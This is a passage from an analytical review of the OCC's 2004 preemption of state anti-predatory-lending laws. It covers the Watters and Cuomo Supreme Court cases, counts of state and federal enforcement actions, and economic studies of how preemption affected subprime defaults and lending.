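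The OCC added two standards of its own. The first barred a national bank from making a consumer loan "based predominantly" on what it could get by foreclosing, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. It targeted lenders who expected the borrower to default and wanted the house.

The OCC's ban covered every consumer loan by a national bank, whereas Georgia's repayment test covered only high-cost mortgages, but the ban required less of the lender. Georgia required lenders to consider the borrower's income, debts and job, and presumed that she could repay if her total debt payments were no more than half of her gross income. The OCC let banks use "any reasonable method" and named credit history as one factor they might consider. Its rule also did not clearly cover a lender who made an unaffordable loan to collect the fees and sell the loan, rather than to obtain the house.

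The second standard prohibited unfair or deceptive lending practices, which added little because the Federal Trade Commission Act already prohibited them. Consumer groups wanted the OCC to name particular abuses, such as flipping. The OCC replied that it had no power to do so, because Congress had given only the Federal Reserve authority to define unfair practices by banks. The OCC could punish flipping in a particular case, but it could not ban it by rule, as Georgia had.

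Much therefore depended on how vigorously the OCC enforced the law. It had about 1,800 examiners, and in February 2003 it had issued detailed guidance on predatory lending. In 2000 it made Providian, a credit card bank, pay customers more than $300 million, and it acted against five more banks over the next three years. But nearly all of these cases concerned credit cards. In the one mortgage case that the OCC cited in detail, Clear Lake National Bank in Texas had to repay a little over $100,000 to about 30 borrowers. Georgia's act had also let borrowers sue for damages themselves.

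### How the OCC defended the rules

The OCC mainly argued that banks now operated nationally and could not follow a different set of rules in each state. It passed on banks' cost figures for credit card notices. Six banks had put the cost of starting to comply with one California law at about $44 million, and another expected to pay $7.1 million for annual statements. For predatory lending laws, the OCC cited one bank that needed 250 days of programming to adapt a single computer system to the laws of three states and the District of Columbia, which is a modest expense for a large bank.

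It also argued that state laws reduced honest subprime lending as well as abusive lending. Comptroller Hawke (2003) contended in *Statement of Comptroller of the Currency John D. Hawke, Jr* that examiners could judge each bank's practices without banning whole types of loan. Researchers disagreed about whether North Carolina's law had reduced credit for risky borrowers.

Hawke added that evidence of predatory lending by national banks was "virtually non-existent". He had some support from nearly two dozen state attorneys general, who had written in a court brief that the abuses were "largely confined" to the subprime market and to lenders that did not take deposits. But the case was about nonbank lenders. The attorneys general were defending the Office of Thrift Supervision's decision that these lenders must again obey state limits on late fees and prepayment penalties.

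When the OCC proposed its own rules, all fifty attorneys general accepted that most complaints did not concern banks. But they warned that most major subprime lenders now belonged to companies that also owned banks. State law still applied to such a lender if it was a sister company of the bank, but the OCC's rules would cover it if its parent made it a subsidiary of a national bank, as First Franklin was.

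In its *Preemption Determination and Order Concerning the Georgia Fair Lending Act* (2003), the OCC addressed why it would object to state laws that further deterred predatory lending if no national bank engaged in it. It answered that preemption does not depend on whether a state law is a good one, and that Georgia's law burdened even honest banks, partly by disrupting the market for loans. By then, however, Georgia had repaired most of that disruption.

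Bagley argued that the laws barely affected national banks' powers and that the OCC had therefore exceeded its authority. He thought the rules turned weak federal protections into a ceiling. He also thought judges should closely review preemption by agencies, since agencies can displace state laws far more easily than Congress can. Iowa's attorney general, speaking to Congress for all fifty states, likewise said that legislators should set the balance between state and federal power.

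### Fees and competition for charters

Some critics suspected the OCC's motives. The agency is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, so it gains income when a bank joins and loses income when one leaves. McCoy and Engel argue that the pressure to attract and keep banks grew as mergers reduced their number. Hawke said in 2002 that the average national bank paid two and a quarter times as much in supervisory fees as the average state bank. Freedom from state lending laws gave banks a reason to pay the higher fees. It also gave national banks less reason to become thrifts, which already had that freedom.

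Within months of the new rules, Hawke pointed to "notable movements of state banks" into the national system, and JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters that same year. The timing fits the critics' account but does not prove preemption caused the moves. JPMorgan Chase, for instance, merged that year with Bank One, which already had a national charter.

The OCC replied that state and national charters were supposed to differ. In the OCC's *Special Interest* (2004), Hawke said the differences "are what make the dual banking system dual". The OCC's chief counsel, Julie Williams, complained that critics had "impugned" the agency's motives. Cayne and Perkins added that the rules could hardly cause banks to migrate to national charters, because they only clarified existing law. But a bank planning to operate nationally might well pay for legal certainty, even if it would eventually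 have won in court.

The evidence on the OCC's motive is circumstantial. The agency had an interest in making its charter attractive, and it advertised the new rules as establishing "symmetry with federal thrifts". But it could have reached the same position by sincerely reading similar statutes in a similar way.

The case of Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, is better evidence that supervisors competed for lenders. Its chief executive had grown unhappy with the OCC's supervision of its national bank. In 2006 officials from the Office of Thrift Supervision visited the company and, according to a Washington Post account that McCoy and Engel cite, presented their agency as a "less antagonistic" regulator. Countrywide's bank became a thrift in March 2007, and its fees covered about 3 percent of the thrift agency's budget that year. Countrywide seems to have wanted a more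 lenient supervisor. Preemption is unlikely to have been the attraction, because both charters offered it.

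## Who could enforce the law against national banks, 2001 to 2009

The OCC's lending rules of January 2004 determined which state laws national banks had to obey, and many still applied. New York, for example, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, and in March 2004 the OCC conceded to Representative Barney Frank that its rules left such laws in force. But a companion rule, issued the same day as the lending rules, barred New York's attorney general from suing a national bank for breaking that law. Only the OCC could act against the bank on the public's behalf.

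The companion rule restrained only state officials, so a borrower could still sue the bank herself. But she often would not know she had a case, because to find out she would have to compare her loan with the bank's loans to other people.

### Visitorial powers

The OCC based the companion rule on an old legal term. In English law a "visitor" had the right to inspect an institution and correct its conduct. The church was the visitor of its own bodies, and the king was the visitor of corporations. A visitor could examine the books at any time, even if he didn't suspect wrongdoing. Congress borrowed the idea in 1864, when it provided that nobody could exercise "visitorial powers" over a national bank unless federal law allowed it. It made an exception for powers "vested in the courts of justice", and the Supreme Court later divided over what that exception meant.

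Everyone agreed that this provision kept state examiners out of national banks. The OCC's regulation also defined visitorial powers to include enforcing "any applicable federal or state laws" on a bank's federally authorized activities. In 2004 the OCC amended the regulation to cover lawsuits as well as administrative proceedings, according to law professor Wilmarth's paper *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2010). The agency reasoned that states should not "achieve indirectly by resort to judicial actions" what they could not do as supervisors.

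The OCC had already extended national banks' immunity to their operating subsidiaries in 2001, when it declared that state law applies to them only as far as it applies to the parent bank. Operating subsidiaries are separate companies, owned by a national bank, that may do only what the bank itself could do. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Lose in Bank Squabble With Feds* (2007) reported that there were about 500 of them and 1,800 national banks. Some of the subsidiaries were large mortgage lenders.

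### Watters v. Wachovia

Wachovia Mortgage was a North Carolina corporation that made home loans in Michigan. Michigan exempted banks from its mortgage-licensing laws but not most of their subsidiaries, so from 1997 the company registered with the state, paid an annual fee, filed reports and let state examiners inspect its books. It belonged to a holding company that also owned Wachovia Bank, a national bank.

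On January 1, 2003, Wachovia Mortgage became an operating subsidiary of Wachovia Bank. Three months later it told Michigan it was giving up its registration because federal law now preempted the state's requirements. Linda Watters, the state's commissioner of financial services, replied that without registration the company could no longer make mortgages in Michigan. Wachovia sued her, and the other 49 states took Michigan's side.

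In April 2007 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Wachovia by 5 to 3, with Justice Clarence Thomas taking no part. Both sides accepted that Michigan could not license or inspect the bank itself. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that Michigan could not license or inspect the bank's mortgage subsidiary either, because the National Bank Act protects a bank's powers whatever corporate structure the bank uses to exercise them. She reasoned that letting every state register and audit the subsidiary would burden the bank's lending as much as letting them audit one of the bank's own departments. She relied on the Act itself, so she did not have to decide how much deference the OCC's 2001 regulation deserved.

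Watters had a good argument from the text. The section that bars state visitation mentions only a "national bank", while a neighboring section lets the OCC examine a bank's "affiliates" too, so Congress evidently knew how to include affiliates. Ginsburg answered that Congress wrote these provisions in 1864 and 1933, before the OCC first allowed operating subsidiaries in 1966. That explains why the statute does not mention operating subsidiaries, but it hardly helps the bank, because a Congress that had never heard of them had not decided to exempt them from state law either.

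Justice John Paul Stevens, joined in dissent by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Antonin Scalia, thought that the Court was giving preemptive force to Congress's silence. He found no evidence that Michigan's rules had ever hampered Wachovia Mortgage, which had followed them for years. The government had said that banks keep such companies separate for lower costs, clearer accounts and easier management, but a bank could get all of those from an ordinary department. The main advantage of a separate corporation, Stevens wrote, is that it shields the bank from the subsidiary's liabilities. Wachovia thus wanted to keep that protection while having the subsidiary treated as part of the bank to avoid examination by Michigan.

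Ginsburg replied that the company had accepted far more federal oversight by becoming an operating subsidiary. This was true, but Stevens pointed out that Michigan's laws protected consumers, while the OCC regulations the majority quoted protected depositors.

He also warned that the decision could drive companies "seeking refuge from state regulation into the arms of federal parents". Wilmarth describes a 2006 case in which Iowa's banking division sued Okoboji Mortgage for refusing to cooperate with an investigation into suspected illegal lending. Okoboji promptly sold itself to Wells Fargo, a national bank, and claimed immunity from further state enforcement.

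Commentators disagreed about how much the Court had decided. Schiltz (2008), in *Damming Watters*, argued that the Court had reversed the old presumption that national banks must obey ordinary state consumer laws. Some of Ginsburg's language supports this reading. For example, she wrote that states may not "curtail or hinder" a national bank's efficient exercise of its powers. But the holding covered only licensing, reporting and inspection, and the Court did not rule on the OCC's 2004 list of preempted state lending laws. Congress later reversed *Watters* in the Dodd-Frank Act.

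### Cuomo v. Clearing House

In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, studied the mortgage data that federal law requires lenders to publish. At several large national banks, Black and Hispanic borrowers seemed to receive high-interest loans significantly more often than white borrowers. He wrote to banks including Citigroup, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo that the disparities were "troubling on their face". The disparities did not prove discrimination, because a lender may lawfully charge more to people with poorer credit, so Spitzer asked the banks for nonpublic information about their lending policies instead of issuing a subpoena.

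The OCC and the Clearing House, a trade group for large banks, sued to stop Spitzer. They argued that only the OCC could enforce New York's discrimination law against the banks, though neither disputed that the banks had to follow it. A federal district court agreed and barred Spitzer from demanding records or suing the banks under that law. An appeals court affirmed the decision in 2007.

New York had more success with Countrywide, whose main mortgage business was outside the OCC's rule. In December 2006 the lender agreed with the attorney general's office on new measures against racial and ethnic disparities in its loan prices, according to an announcement that McCoy and Engel cite.

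Andrew Cuomo had succeeded Spitzer by June 2009, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that a state may sue a national bank to enforce a valid state law. Scalia, writing for the majority, found it bizarre that a state law could bind a bank while the state had no power to enforce it: "The bark remains, but the bite does not." He relied on cases that treated visitation and law enforcement as different powers. In 1924, for example, the Court had let Missouri sue a national bank to enforce the state's ban on branch banking. Scalia also noted that nobody believed federal agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission were barred from enforcing their laws against national banks, as they would be if every attempt to make a bank obey the law were visitation.

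The OCC had tried to soften its position by saying states could still apply their laws on contracts, debt collection, taxes and crimes. Scalia found no basis for this exception in the statute or the text of the regulation.

Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, thought the term "visitorial powers" ambiguous enough that the Court should have deferred to the OCC. His historical evidence was better than Scalia's tone suggests. He cited an 1874 case in which Wisconsin's attorney general sued to make two railroads obey the state's maximum fares, and the state supreme court treated the suit as an exercise of visitorial power. He also pointed to specific permissions Congress had given the states, such as letting state auditors check a national bank's records for unclaimed property. He argued that Congress would not have needed to grant them if visitation meant only the general examination of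 a bank.

New York won only in part. The Court lifted the ban on lawsuits but upheld the ban on subpoenas that the attorney general issues on his own authority, because demanding records without a judge's involvement is a visitor's power. Cuomo therefore could not simply resume Spitzer's inquiry. He would first have to write a complaint from the public loan data and whatever borrowers told him, and persuade a judge that it stated a plausible case. Only then could he obtain the banks' files through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence, and a judge could limit his requests. Scalia saw this as protection against "fishing expeditions". It also makes discrimination harder to pursue, because the bank holds most of the evidence that separates a lawful price difference from an unlawful one.

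Ginsburg and Justices David Souter and Stephen Breyer voted for the OCC's position in *Watters* but against it in *Cuomo*. Wilmarth suggests that the mortgage crisis, which broke out between the two decisions, had shaken their confidence in the agency. He acknowledges that this is an inference, as the majority never mentioned the crisis. He was also the main author of a brief that state regulators filed on New York's side. A simpler explanation is that Michigan wanted to license and inspect, which is visitation under any definition, whereas New York wanted to sue. At oral argument in *Cuomo*, Ginsburg insisted that *Watters* had decided only whether to treat a subsidiary like a division of its bank.

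### Counting enforcement actions

The states told the Court that the OCC had blocked their enforcement while doing little of its own. Wilmarth gathered most of the figures in the table below. The count for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices nonbank lenders, comes from Congress's auditor, the GAO.

| Enforcer | Actions | Period | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State banking agencies | More than 4,000 | 2003 | Enforcement after complaints about abusive lending |
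| States | 3,694 | 2006 | Enforcement against mortgage lenders and brokers |
| OCC | 13 | 1995–2007 | Public orders against national banks under consumer-protection laws |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | 5 or 6 | 2000–2008 | Enforcement against federal thrifts for unfair and deceptive practices |
| Federal Trade Commission | 19 | Up to January 2004 | Complaints about predatory lending |

The state and OCC counts measure different things, so the large gap between them should be read with caution. The states policed a large number of mortgage brokers and finance companies, many of them small, while the OCC was responsible for about 1,800 banks and their subsidiaries. Each action counts once, whether it is a state's fine against a one-person brokerage or the OCC's order against Providian for more than $300 million. The state figures cover single years, and the 2003 figure may also include loans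 other than mortgages.

Some of the differences make the OCC's record look better than it was on mortgages. Its 13 orders cover every kind of consumer law, most were against small banks, and the largest concerned credit cards. National banks and their subsidiaries made 19.2 percent of subprime mortgages in 2006, according to a National Consumer Law Center study that Wilmarth cites. They faced an average of one public consumer order a year, while states brought thousands of actions against other lenders. Market share alone cannot explain a gap that large. The number of small brokers might explain much of it, as might the problems that OCC examiners corrected privately, which no count includes.

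### Household, Ameriquest and Countrywide

Among the states' thousands of actions, the largest mortgage cases were joint settlements. In October 2002 Household International, a consumer finance company, agreed to pay borrowers up to $484 million to settle claims by state attorneys general and banking regulators that it had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans. Ameriquest, one of the largest subprime lenders, agreed in January 2006 to pay $325 million to settle similar claims by 49 states and the District of Columbia.

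In the Countrywide settlement of October 2008, Bank of America, which had bought the company that summer, promised to ease the terms of Countrywide borrowers' mortgages. The states valued this relief at about $8.4 billion, but the figure is not comparable with the cash in the other two settlements because it consisted mostly of payments that borrowers would no longer owe, many of which they could not have made anyway. The settlement also came after the housing market had collapsed.

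The OCC did not supervise the mortgage businesses of Household or Ameriquest. It had supervised Countrywide's national bank until March 2007, but Countrywide's main mortgage lender was a sister company of the bank and remained subject to state law. The three settlements are therefore good evidence that attorneys general could take on very large lenders, but they do not show what the attorneys general would have found at national banks.

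Six former Comptrollers made a related point in a brief supporting the OCC in *Cuomo*. They blamed the crisis mainly on nonbank lenders and brokers, which, they wrote, "are – and always have been – subject to" state enforcement. The damage these lenders did raises a fair question about how effective state enforcement was. But their account leaves out lenders that national banks owned. *Neglect and Inaction*, a critique by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, reports that high-priced subprime loans made up more than 62 percent of the first-lien home purchase mortgages that National City Bank and its subsidiary First Franklin made in 2006. First Franklin was under OCC supervision. High prices do not prove abuse, but after *Watters* state examiners could not check whether such loans were abusive.

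Wilmarth argues that Household and Ameriquest also gained protection from the states when HSBC and Citigroup bought them or their affiliates. This is less convincing than the Okoboji case. When HSBC agreed to buy Household in November 2002, HSBC's main American bank still had a New York state charter. And a lender escaped state supervision only if its new owner made it a subsidiary of a national bank, whereas a holding company could instead own the lender and the bank separately.

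### Correcting banks in private

The OCC argued that a count of its public orders left out most of its work. It had written in *Combating Abusive Lending* that, as the sole regulator of national banks, it could act for their customers in every state. John C. Dugan, who had succeeded Hawke as Comptroller, told a House committee in June 2007 that the agency combined guidance, supervision, enforcement and complaint handling (*Statement of John C. Dugan*, 2007). The OCC (2007) summarized the approach as "supervision first, enforcement if necessary".

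Federal law requires examiners to visit a bank every 12 months, or every 18 if it is small and sound. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank has charged 400 borrowers a $250 fee that their contracts did not allow. She puts it in her report, the bank refunds $100,000 and changes its procedures, and the OCC issues no public order. If the bank resists, the OCC can negotiate a written commitment from its directors, or go further and issue a public order or impose a fine. A state attorney general might have learned of the fee only after enough borrowers noticed it and complained, and might then have spent years in court.

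This is an advantage over lawsuits, but outsiders cannot tell how often it worked, because a supervisor will issue few public orders whether it fixes problems early or overlooks them. The federal banking regulators told the GAO that they saw little predatory lending at the institutions they supervised, but they were assessing the results of their own supervision. McCoy and Engel add that banks could delay or weaken private agreements, some of which no court would enforce. They write that such delays by thrifts and their regulators increased the cost of the 1980s savings and loan crisis to taxpayers.

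The OCC also had considerable discretion in enforcing its own standards. It had to require a corrective plan when a bank failed to meet a standard in a binding regulation, but it could decide whether to ask for one when the standard was only in a guideline. During the mortgage boom, the OCC and the other federal banking regulators dealt with risky home loans mostly through guidance. When customers called the OCC about a factual or contract dispute with their bank, it first advised them to "consult an attorney".

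The OCC also rarely used the power to enforce state law that it was defending against the states. Of its 13 public consumer orders between 1995 and 2007, only the one against Providian charged a bank with violating state law. According to Wilmarth, the OCC acted in that case only after the public had learned that a California prosecutor was investigating the bank.

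## Whether preemption led to riskier lending

Economists have studied the loans themselves, because counts of enforcement actions do not show whether borrowers ended up with worse loans. From February 2004, the OCC's rules let a national bank in New Jersey ignore the state's anti-predatory-lending law, while an independent mortgage company there still had to obey it. In Pennsylvania, whose law merely copied the federal act of 1994, the rules changed little for either lender. Researchers call this a natural experiment because circumstances sorted the lenders into groups that could be compared.

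### Comparing lenders, states and years

Comparing national banks' loans before and after 2004 would be misleading, because lending standards fell at almost every kind of lender during the boom. The invented figures below, in defaults per 100 loans, show how researchers try to correct for this.

| | Before the 2004 rules | After the 2004 rules | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| National banks, states with a law | 6 | 12 | 6 |
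| Other lenders, states with a law | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| National banks, states without a law | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| Other lenders, states without a law | 14 | 17 | 3 |

In states with a law, national banks' defaults rose by 6 per 100 loans. Other lenders there still had to obey the law, and their defaults rose by 3, which suggests that half of the national banks' rise came from the general decline in standards. Some of the remaining 3 might reflect changes at national banks unrelated to state law, such as easier access to funding. In states without a law, where the preemption rules had nothing to displace, national banks' defaults rose by 1 more than other lenders' did. Subtracting that 1 from the remaining 3 gives the estimated effect of preemption, which is 2 extra defaults per 100 loans.

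The estimate is wrong if something else happened to national banks after 2004 only in the states with laws. It is also wrong if other lenders changed their behavior because national banks had become exempt from those laws, since they would then be a poor benchmark. There is evidence that other lenders did change their behavior.

### Whether the state laws worked

Preemption could do harm only if the state laws had been doing some good. *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2011) tested whether they had, using about 1.2 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006 and followed to the end of 2008. It compared states with and without laws, adjusting for borrowers' credit scores, loan size relative to home value, local house prices and unemployment. It counted eight states, including Pennsylvania, Ohio, Florida and Nevada, as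 having no law because their statutes went no further than the federal act. Some of those states had passed their statutes mainly to stop their own cities from regulating lenders.

The laws clearly reduced the use of prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for paying off a loan early and so make it expensive to refinance out of a bad one. Such penalties were about 13 percent less likely in states with laws, and 43 percent less likely among borrowers with credit scores below 620. Across the whole sample, the laws did not reduce adjustable-rate loans that let borrowers postpone paying down their debt, partly because California, a huge market for these loans, had a law that did not require lenders to check whether borrowers could repay. States that required such a check, or required counseling, had fewer of these loans.

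The evidence on defaults is less certain. Borrowers in states with laws were about a quarter less likely to fall 90 days behind. But when White and colleagues counted the eight copycat states as having laws, the difference shrank to 4 percent. They suggest Florida and Nevada may explain this, as both had weak laws and many foreclosures. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the estimate depends heavily on how the researchers classified a few states with unusual housing markets.

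White and colleagues also compared ZIP codes within five miles of a state border, where borrowers on both sides faced similar housing and job markets. In these ZIP codes, the laws still reduced prepayment penalties, but their effect on defaults was much weaker. For prime and subprime borrowers together, that effect appeared only in refinancing. This comparison has its own weakness, because the states with the most subprime lending have no major housing markets on their borders.

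State laws also seem to have reduced lending, as the OCC had warned. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) describes several studies that found this. Elliehausen, Staten and Steinbuks (2006), for example, examined the records of eight large lenders and found fewer subprime loans in states with such laws. Ho and Pennington-Cross (2008) compared neighboring counties across state borders and found fewer subprime applications and loans where the laws were stricter. White and colleagues, who reviewed much the same research, add that weak laws had little effect on total lending and that the laws raised interest rates only slightly, and only on fixed-rate loans.

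Whether less lending is harmful depends on which loans disappeared. If a law prevents flipping, the number of subprime loans falls and only the lender is worse off. But if it leads lenders to refuse someone who would have repaid, that person loses a home. According to White and colleagues, one working paper found that loans in states with such laws had fewer risky features, while borrowers' credit quality was about the same as elsewhere. This suggests the laws changed the loans more than they shut out risky borrowers, though lenders may still have refused some people who would have repaid.

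### Defaults on national banks' loans

In *The Preemption Effect* (2010), Ding, Quercia and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure how the OCC's rules affected defaults. They published a version in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* in 2012. They matched records of mortgages that lenders had pooled and sold to investors to federal data that identify each lender's supervisor. The resulting sample had about 1.07 million loans to borrowers below prime quality, made between 2002 and 2006 by national banks, their subsidiaries or independent mortgage companies. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

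Ding and colleagues found the clearest effect in fixed-rate refinancing. Before the preemption rules, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35 percent lower in states with anti-predatory-lending laws than in states without them. For loans made in 2005 and 2006, the gap was only 21 percent. The gap barely changed for independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey the state laws. The researchers concluded that preemption had raised the odds of default on national banks' fixed-rate refinance loans by about 20 percent. The table gives the equivalent figure for each type of loan.

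| Type of loan | Share of the sample | Estimated effect on odds of default, loans made in 2004 | Loans made in 2005–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinance, fixed rate | 17% | +20% | +20% |
| Refinance, adjustable rate | 31% | +1% | 0 |
| Home purchase, fixed rate | 13% | +2% | −10% |
| Home purchase, adjustable rate | 38% | −23% | −31% |

The harmful effect appears only in fixed-rate refinance loans, which make up about a sixth of the sample and have the lowest default rate. About 12 percent of borrowers with these loans fell seriously behind, compared with 29 percent of those who bought a home with an adjustable-rate loan. On adjustable-rate purchase loans, national banks' record worsened less than that of the independent companies. The report's conclusion that preemption "consistently increased the default risk" of national banks' loans in these states is therefore too strong.

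Ding and colleagues attribute the difference between refinancing and purchases to the state laws' focus on refinancing. North Carolina's law did not cover home purchases. This focus doesn't explain why they found no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing, but the Parity Act of 1982 may. It had already overridden many state restrictions on adjustable-rate loans for both banks and independent companies, so the OCC's rules gave national banks less of an advantage for these loans.

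The 20 percent figure also depends on whether changes in default rates are measured proportionally or in percentage points. Before any adjustment for borrowers' credit or local conditions, the default rate on fixed-rate refinance loans in states with laws rose from 2.8 percent to 8.7 percent for national banks and from 8.7 percent to 14.4 percent for independent companies. Both rates rose by nearly 6 percentage points, but the national banks' rate tripled while the independents' rose by about two-thirds. The study compares proportional changes, so it shows a much worse deterioration at national banks. That choice is legitimate, but a critic could fairly compare percentage points instead.

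The study has two further limits. Its final calculation divides the change at national banks by the change at independent companies within the states that had laws, and states without laws cancel out. If national banks were lowering their standards everywhere for another reason, the calculation would wrongly attribute this to preemption. The sample also includes only loans still active in December 2006, so the older loans are those that had survived until then. A loan made in 2002 that failed in 2004, for example, is missing.

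### Prepayment penalties and the response of competitors

If preemption made national banks' loans riskier, the terms of those loans should have changed. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) examines nearly 7 million mortgages made from 2002 to 2005, all of which lenders had sold to investors. In states with lending laws, national banks became about 15 percentage points more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty after the preemption rules took effect. That is a large change, since about 30 percent of all the loans had one. The paper treats JPMorgan Chase and HSBC as national banks throughout, so the banks' change of charter in 2004 does not distort the result.

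National banks also began lending to weaker borrowers, but most of the apparent change also occurred in states with no law to preempt. In states with such laws, the average credit score of national banks' borrowers fell by about 41 points relative to other lenders' customers. In the full triple comparison, which adds the states without laws, the fall was only about 10 points. The effect on prepayment penalties also shrank in that comparison but remained substantial.

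The rules also made national banks' loans easier to sell, because the loans no longer carried the risk under state law that had alarmed the rating agencies in Georgia. National banks became about 5 percent more likely to sell a loan, and a bank that sells a loan has less reason to care whether the borrower repays.

Di Maggio and colleagues then studied how competitors reacted. Independent companies in states with a law still could not freely add prepayment penalties, and they did not add more of them. But in counties where national banks had a large share of the market, competitors made about 5 percent more interest-only loans and about 6 percent more loans that postponed repayment of the debt. The state laws did not directly restrict these features. The complex mortgages that competitors made in these counties after the preemption rules were also about 5 percent more likely to default. Competitors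 hardly changed their lending in counties where national banks had a small share.

*Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar 2019), the final version of the study, keeps both main findings and adds that competitors attracted borrowers to these loans with teaser rates, which start low and rise later. Preemption thus seems to have affected borrowers who never dealt with a national bank. The finding also shows a weakness in the state laws, which restricted some risky loan features but left lenders free to compete by offering others.

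It also complicates the results of Ding and colleagues, who used independent companies as their benchmark. If preemption led independent companies to make worse adjustable-rate loans to keep their customers, more of their borrowers would default, and national banks would look better by comparison even though preemption had harmed the customers of both. This could explain why Ding and colleagues found no harmful effect on adjustable-rate loans. But independent companies also relied heavily on selling loans to investors, who increasingly wanted risky mortgages, so these companies might have lowered their standards even without preemption.

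### Lending, house prices and jobs

Di Maggio and Kermani looked for effects on whole counties. National banks' share of home-purchase loans in 2003 ranged from 5 percent to 88 percent across counties. If preemption increased lending, lending should have risen most where national banks already had a large share and the state had a law that preemption displaced. The researchers compared these counties with counties where national banks had a smaller share, and made the same comparison in states without such laws.

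In states whose laws were preempted, counties where national banks were most important had 11 to 15 percent more lending a year after the rules than counties where they were least important. By the study's estimate, a 10 percent increase in lending added 3.3 percentage points to annual growth in house prices, which would raise prices by about 10 percent between 2004 and 2006. It also added about 2 percent to jobs in shops and restaurants, which depend on local spending.

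However, preemption seems to have helped national banks keep up with other lenders rather than take over the market. In states without anti-predatory-lending laws, national banks' home-purchase lending fell by about 7 percent relative to other lenders' after 2004, because independent companies were growing fast by selling their loans. In states with these laws, national banks roughly kept pace.

The effect on defaults reversed. During the boom, serious delinquencies were about 30 percent lower in the counties where preemption mattered most. Easy credit and rising house prices let homeowners short of money refinance or sell. From 2008 to 2010, delinquencies in the same counties were about 30 percent higher. An examiner who judged national banks by their 2005 default rates would therefore have seen little cause for concern, even if the loans were becoming riskier.

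Di Maggio and Kermani acknowledge that their evidence is weaker for the bust than for the boom. They found no comparable boom where national banks were important in states without anti-predatory-lending laws, and a comparison of neighborhoods on either side of state borders gave similar results for lending and house prices. For the bust, they could not use the timing of the rules and could only show that the counties with bigger booms later had bigger collapses. Something else about those counties might have made them suffer more in the recession.

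The study's most striking claim, made in its introduction, is that the extra lending that resulted from preemption accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the rise in house prices. But the calculation behind this claim is based on the growth of subprime and similar lending by every kind of lender, about $140 billion between 2003 and 2005, and puts the effect of that growth on prices at 17 percent or somewhat more. That is the effect of easier credit as a whole, only part of which resulted from preemption. Di Maggio went further than his research does when he said, in a Columbia Business School announcement, that national banks and deregulation had played "a pivotal role in triggering the subprime crisis".

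### How much of the market was exempt

Critics and defenders of preemption count different lenders and different loans, so they cite very different figures for the share of risky lending that was not subject to state law.

| Share | Lenders it counts | Loans it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 19.2% in 2006 | National banks and their subsidiaries | Subprime mortgages |
| 16% in 2004, 46% in 2007 | All lenders that federal rules exempted, including thrifts | High-cost mortgages in states with anti-predatory-lending laws |
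| 40% for 2002–2006 | National banks and their subsidiaries | The sample used by Ding and colleagues, which leaves out thrifts, state banks and credit unions |
| 31% in 2003 | National banks and their subsidiaries | Home-purchase mortgages of every kind, in the average county |

The first figure, which Wilmarth took from the National Consumer Law Center, bears most directly on the OCC because it includes only lenders that the OCC supervised. The second, which Ding and colleagues report, is more relevant to preemption as a whole because thrifts had been exempt since 1996. It covers "high-cost" loans, a category based on interest rates that only partly overlaps with subprime lending.

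The exempt lenders' share of these loans rose from 16 to 46 percent partly because other lenders cut back. The subprime market began to collapse in late 2006, and many independent companies failed. If exempt lenders had made as many loans in 2007 as in 2004, while all the others cut back by a little more than three-quarters, the exempt share would still have risen from 16 to 46 percent. Part of the increase also came from national banks buying independent companies. Those purchases extended preemption to more lenders, but they also mean that some of the risk that appeared at national banks after 2004 came with the companies they bought.

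### The argument that preemption was not to blame

By any of these counts, lenders outside the OCC's supervision made most subprime loans. Bailey, in *A Defense of the Doctrine of Preemption* (2014), argues on this basis that preemption did not contribute to the subprime crisis at all, because it never applied to state-regulated lenders. She cites an article by Joseph Mason and co-authors (2010) that also disputes the charges that preemption caused the crisis and that federal regulators were lax.

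Some of the best evidence for this side comes from Ding and colleagues, who oppose preemption. Among adjustable-rate purchase loans made in 2005 and 2006 in states with effective laws, 37 percent of borrowers from independent companies, which still had to obey state law, fell 90 days behind, compared with 21 percent of national banks' borrowers. After Ding and colleagues adjusted for borrowers' credit and local conditions, national banks still did better on every type of loan and in every period. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that federal supervision simply allowed bad lending. But they do not show that preemption was harmless, because national banks could have made better loans than their competitors and still have made worse loans than they did before.

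The geography of subprime lending also supports the defenders' case. White and colleagues name California, Arizona, Nevada and Florida as the states with the highest rates of subprime lending. Arizona had no anti-predatory-lending law, and Florida's and Nevada's did not go beyond federal law, so the OCC's rules displaced almost nothing in those three states. California had a law, but it lacked the requirement that might have mattered most. Anyone who attributes the crisis to preemption has to explain why it was so severe in states with so little law to preempt.

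The Federal Reserve could have regulated all of these lenders. The 1994 act had given it broad power over mortgages priced below the act's thresholds, whoever made them, but it did not use that power until 2008, as White and colleagues note. A national rule requiring lenders to check borrowers' ability to repay would have applied to an independent company in Arizona as well as to a national bank in New Jersey. The Federal Reserve's inaction was probably a larger failure than the OCC's rules, since it affected far more loans. It also made those rules more harmful, because no strong federal standard replaced the state laws that the OCC displaced.

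Bailey is therefore right about most subprime loans but goes too far in clearing preemption of all blame. The argument leaves out preemption's effect on the national banks' own loans and the evidence that other lenders copied those banks' risk-taking where the two competed.

### Riskier loans and the causes of the crisis

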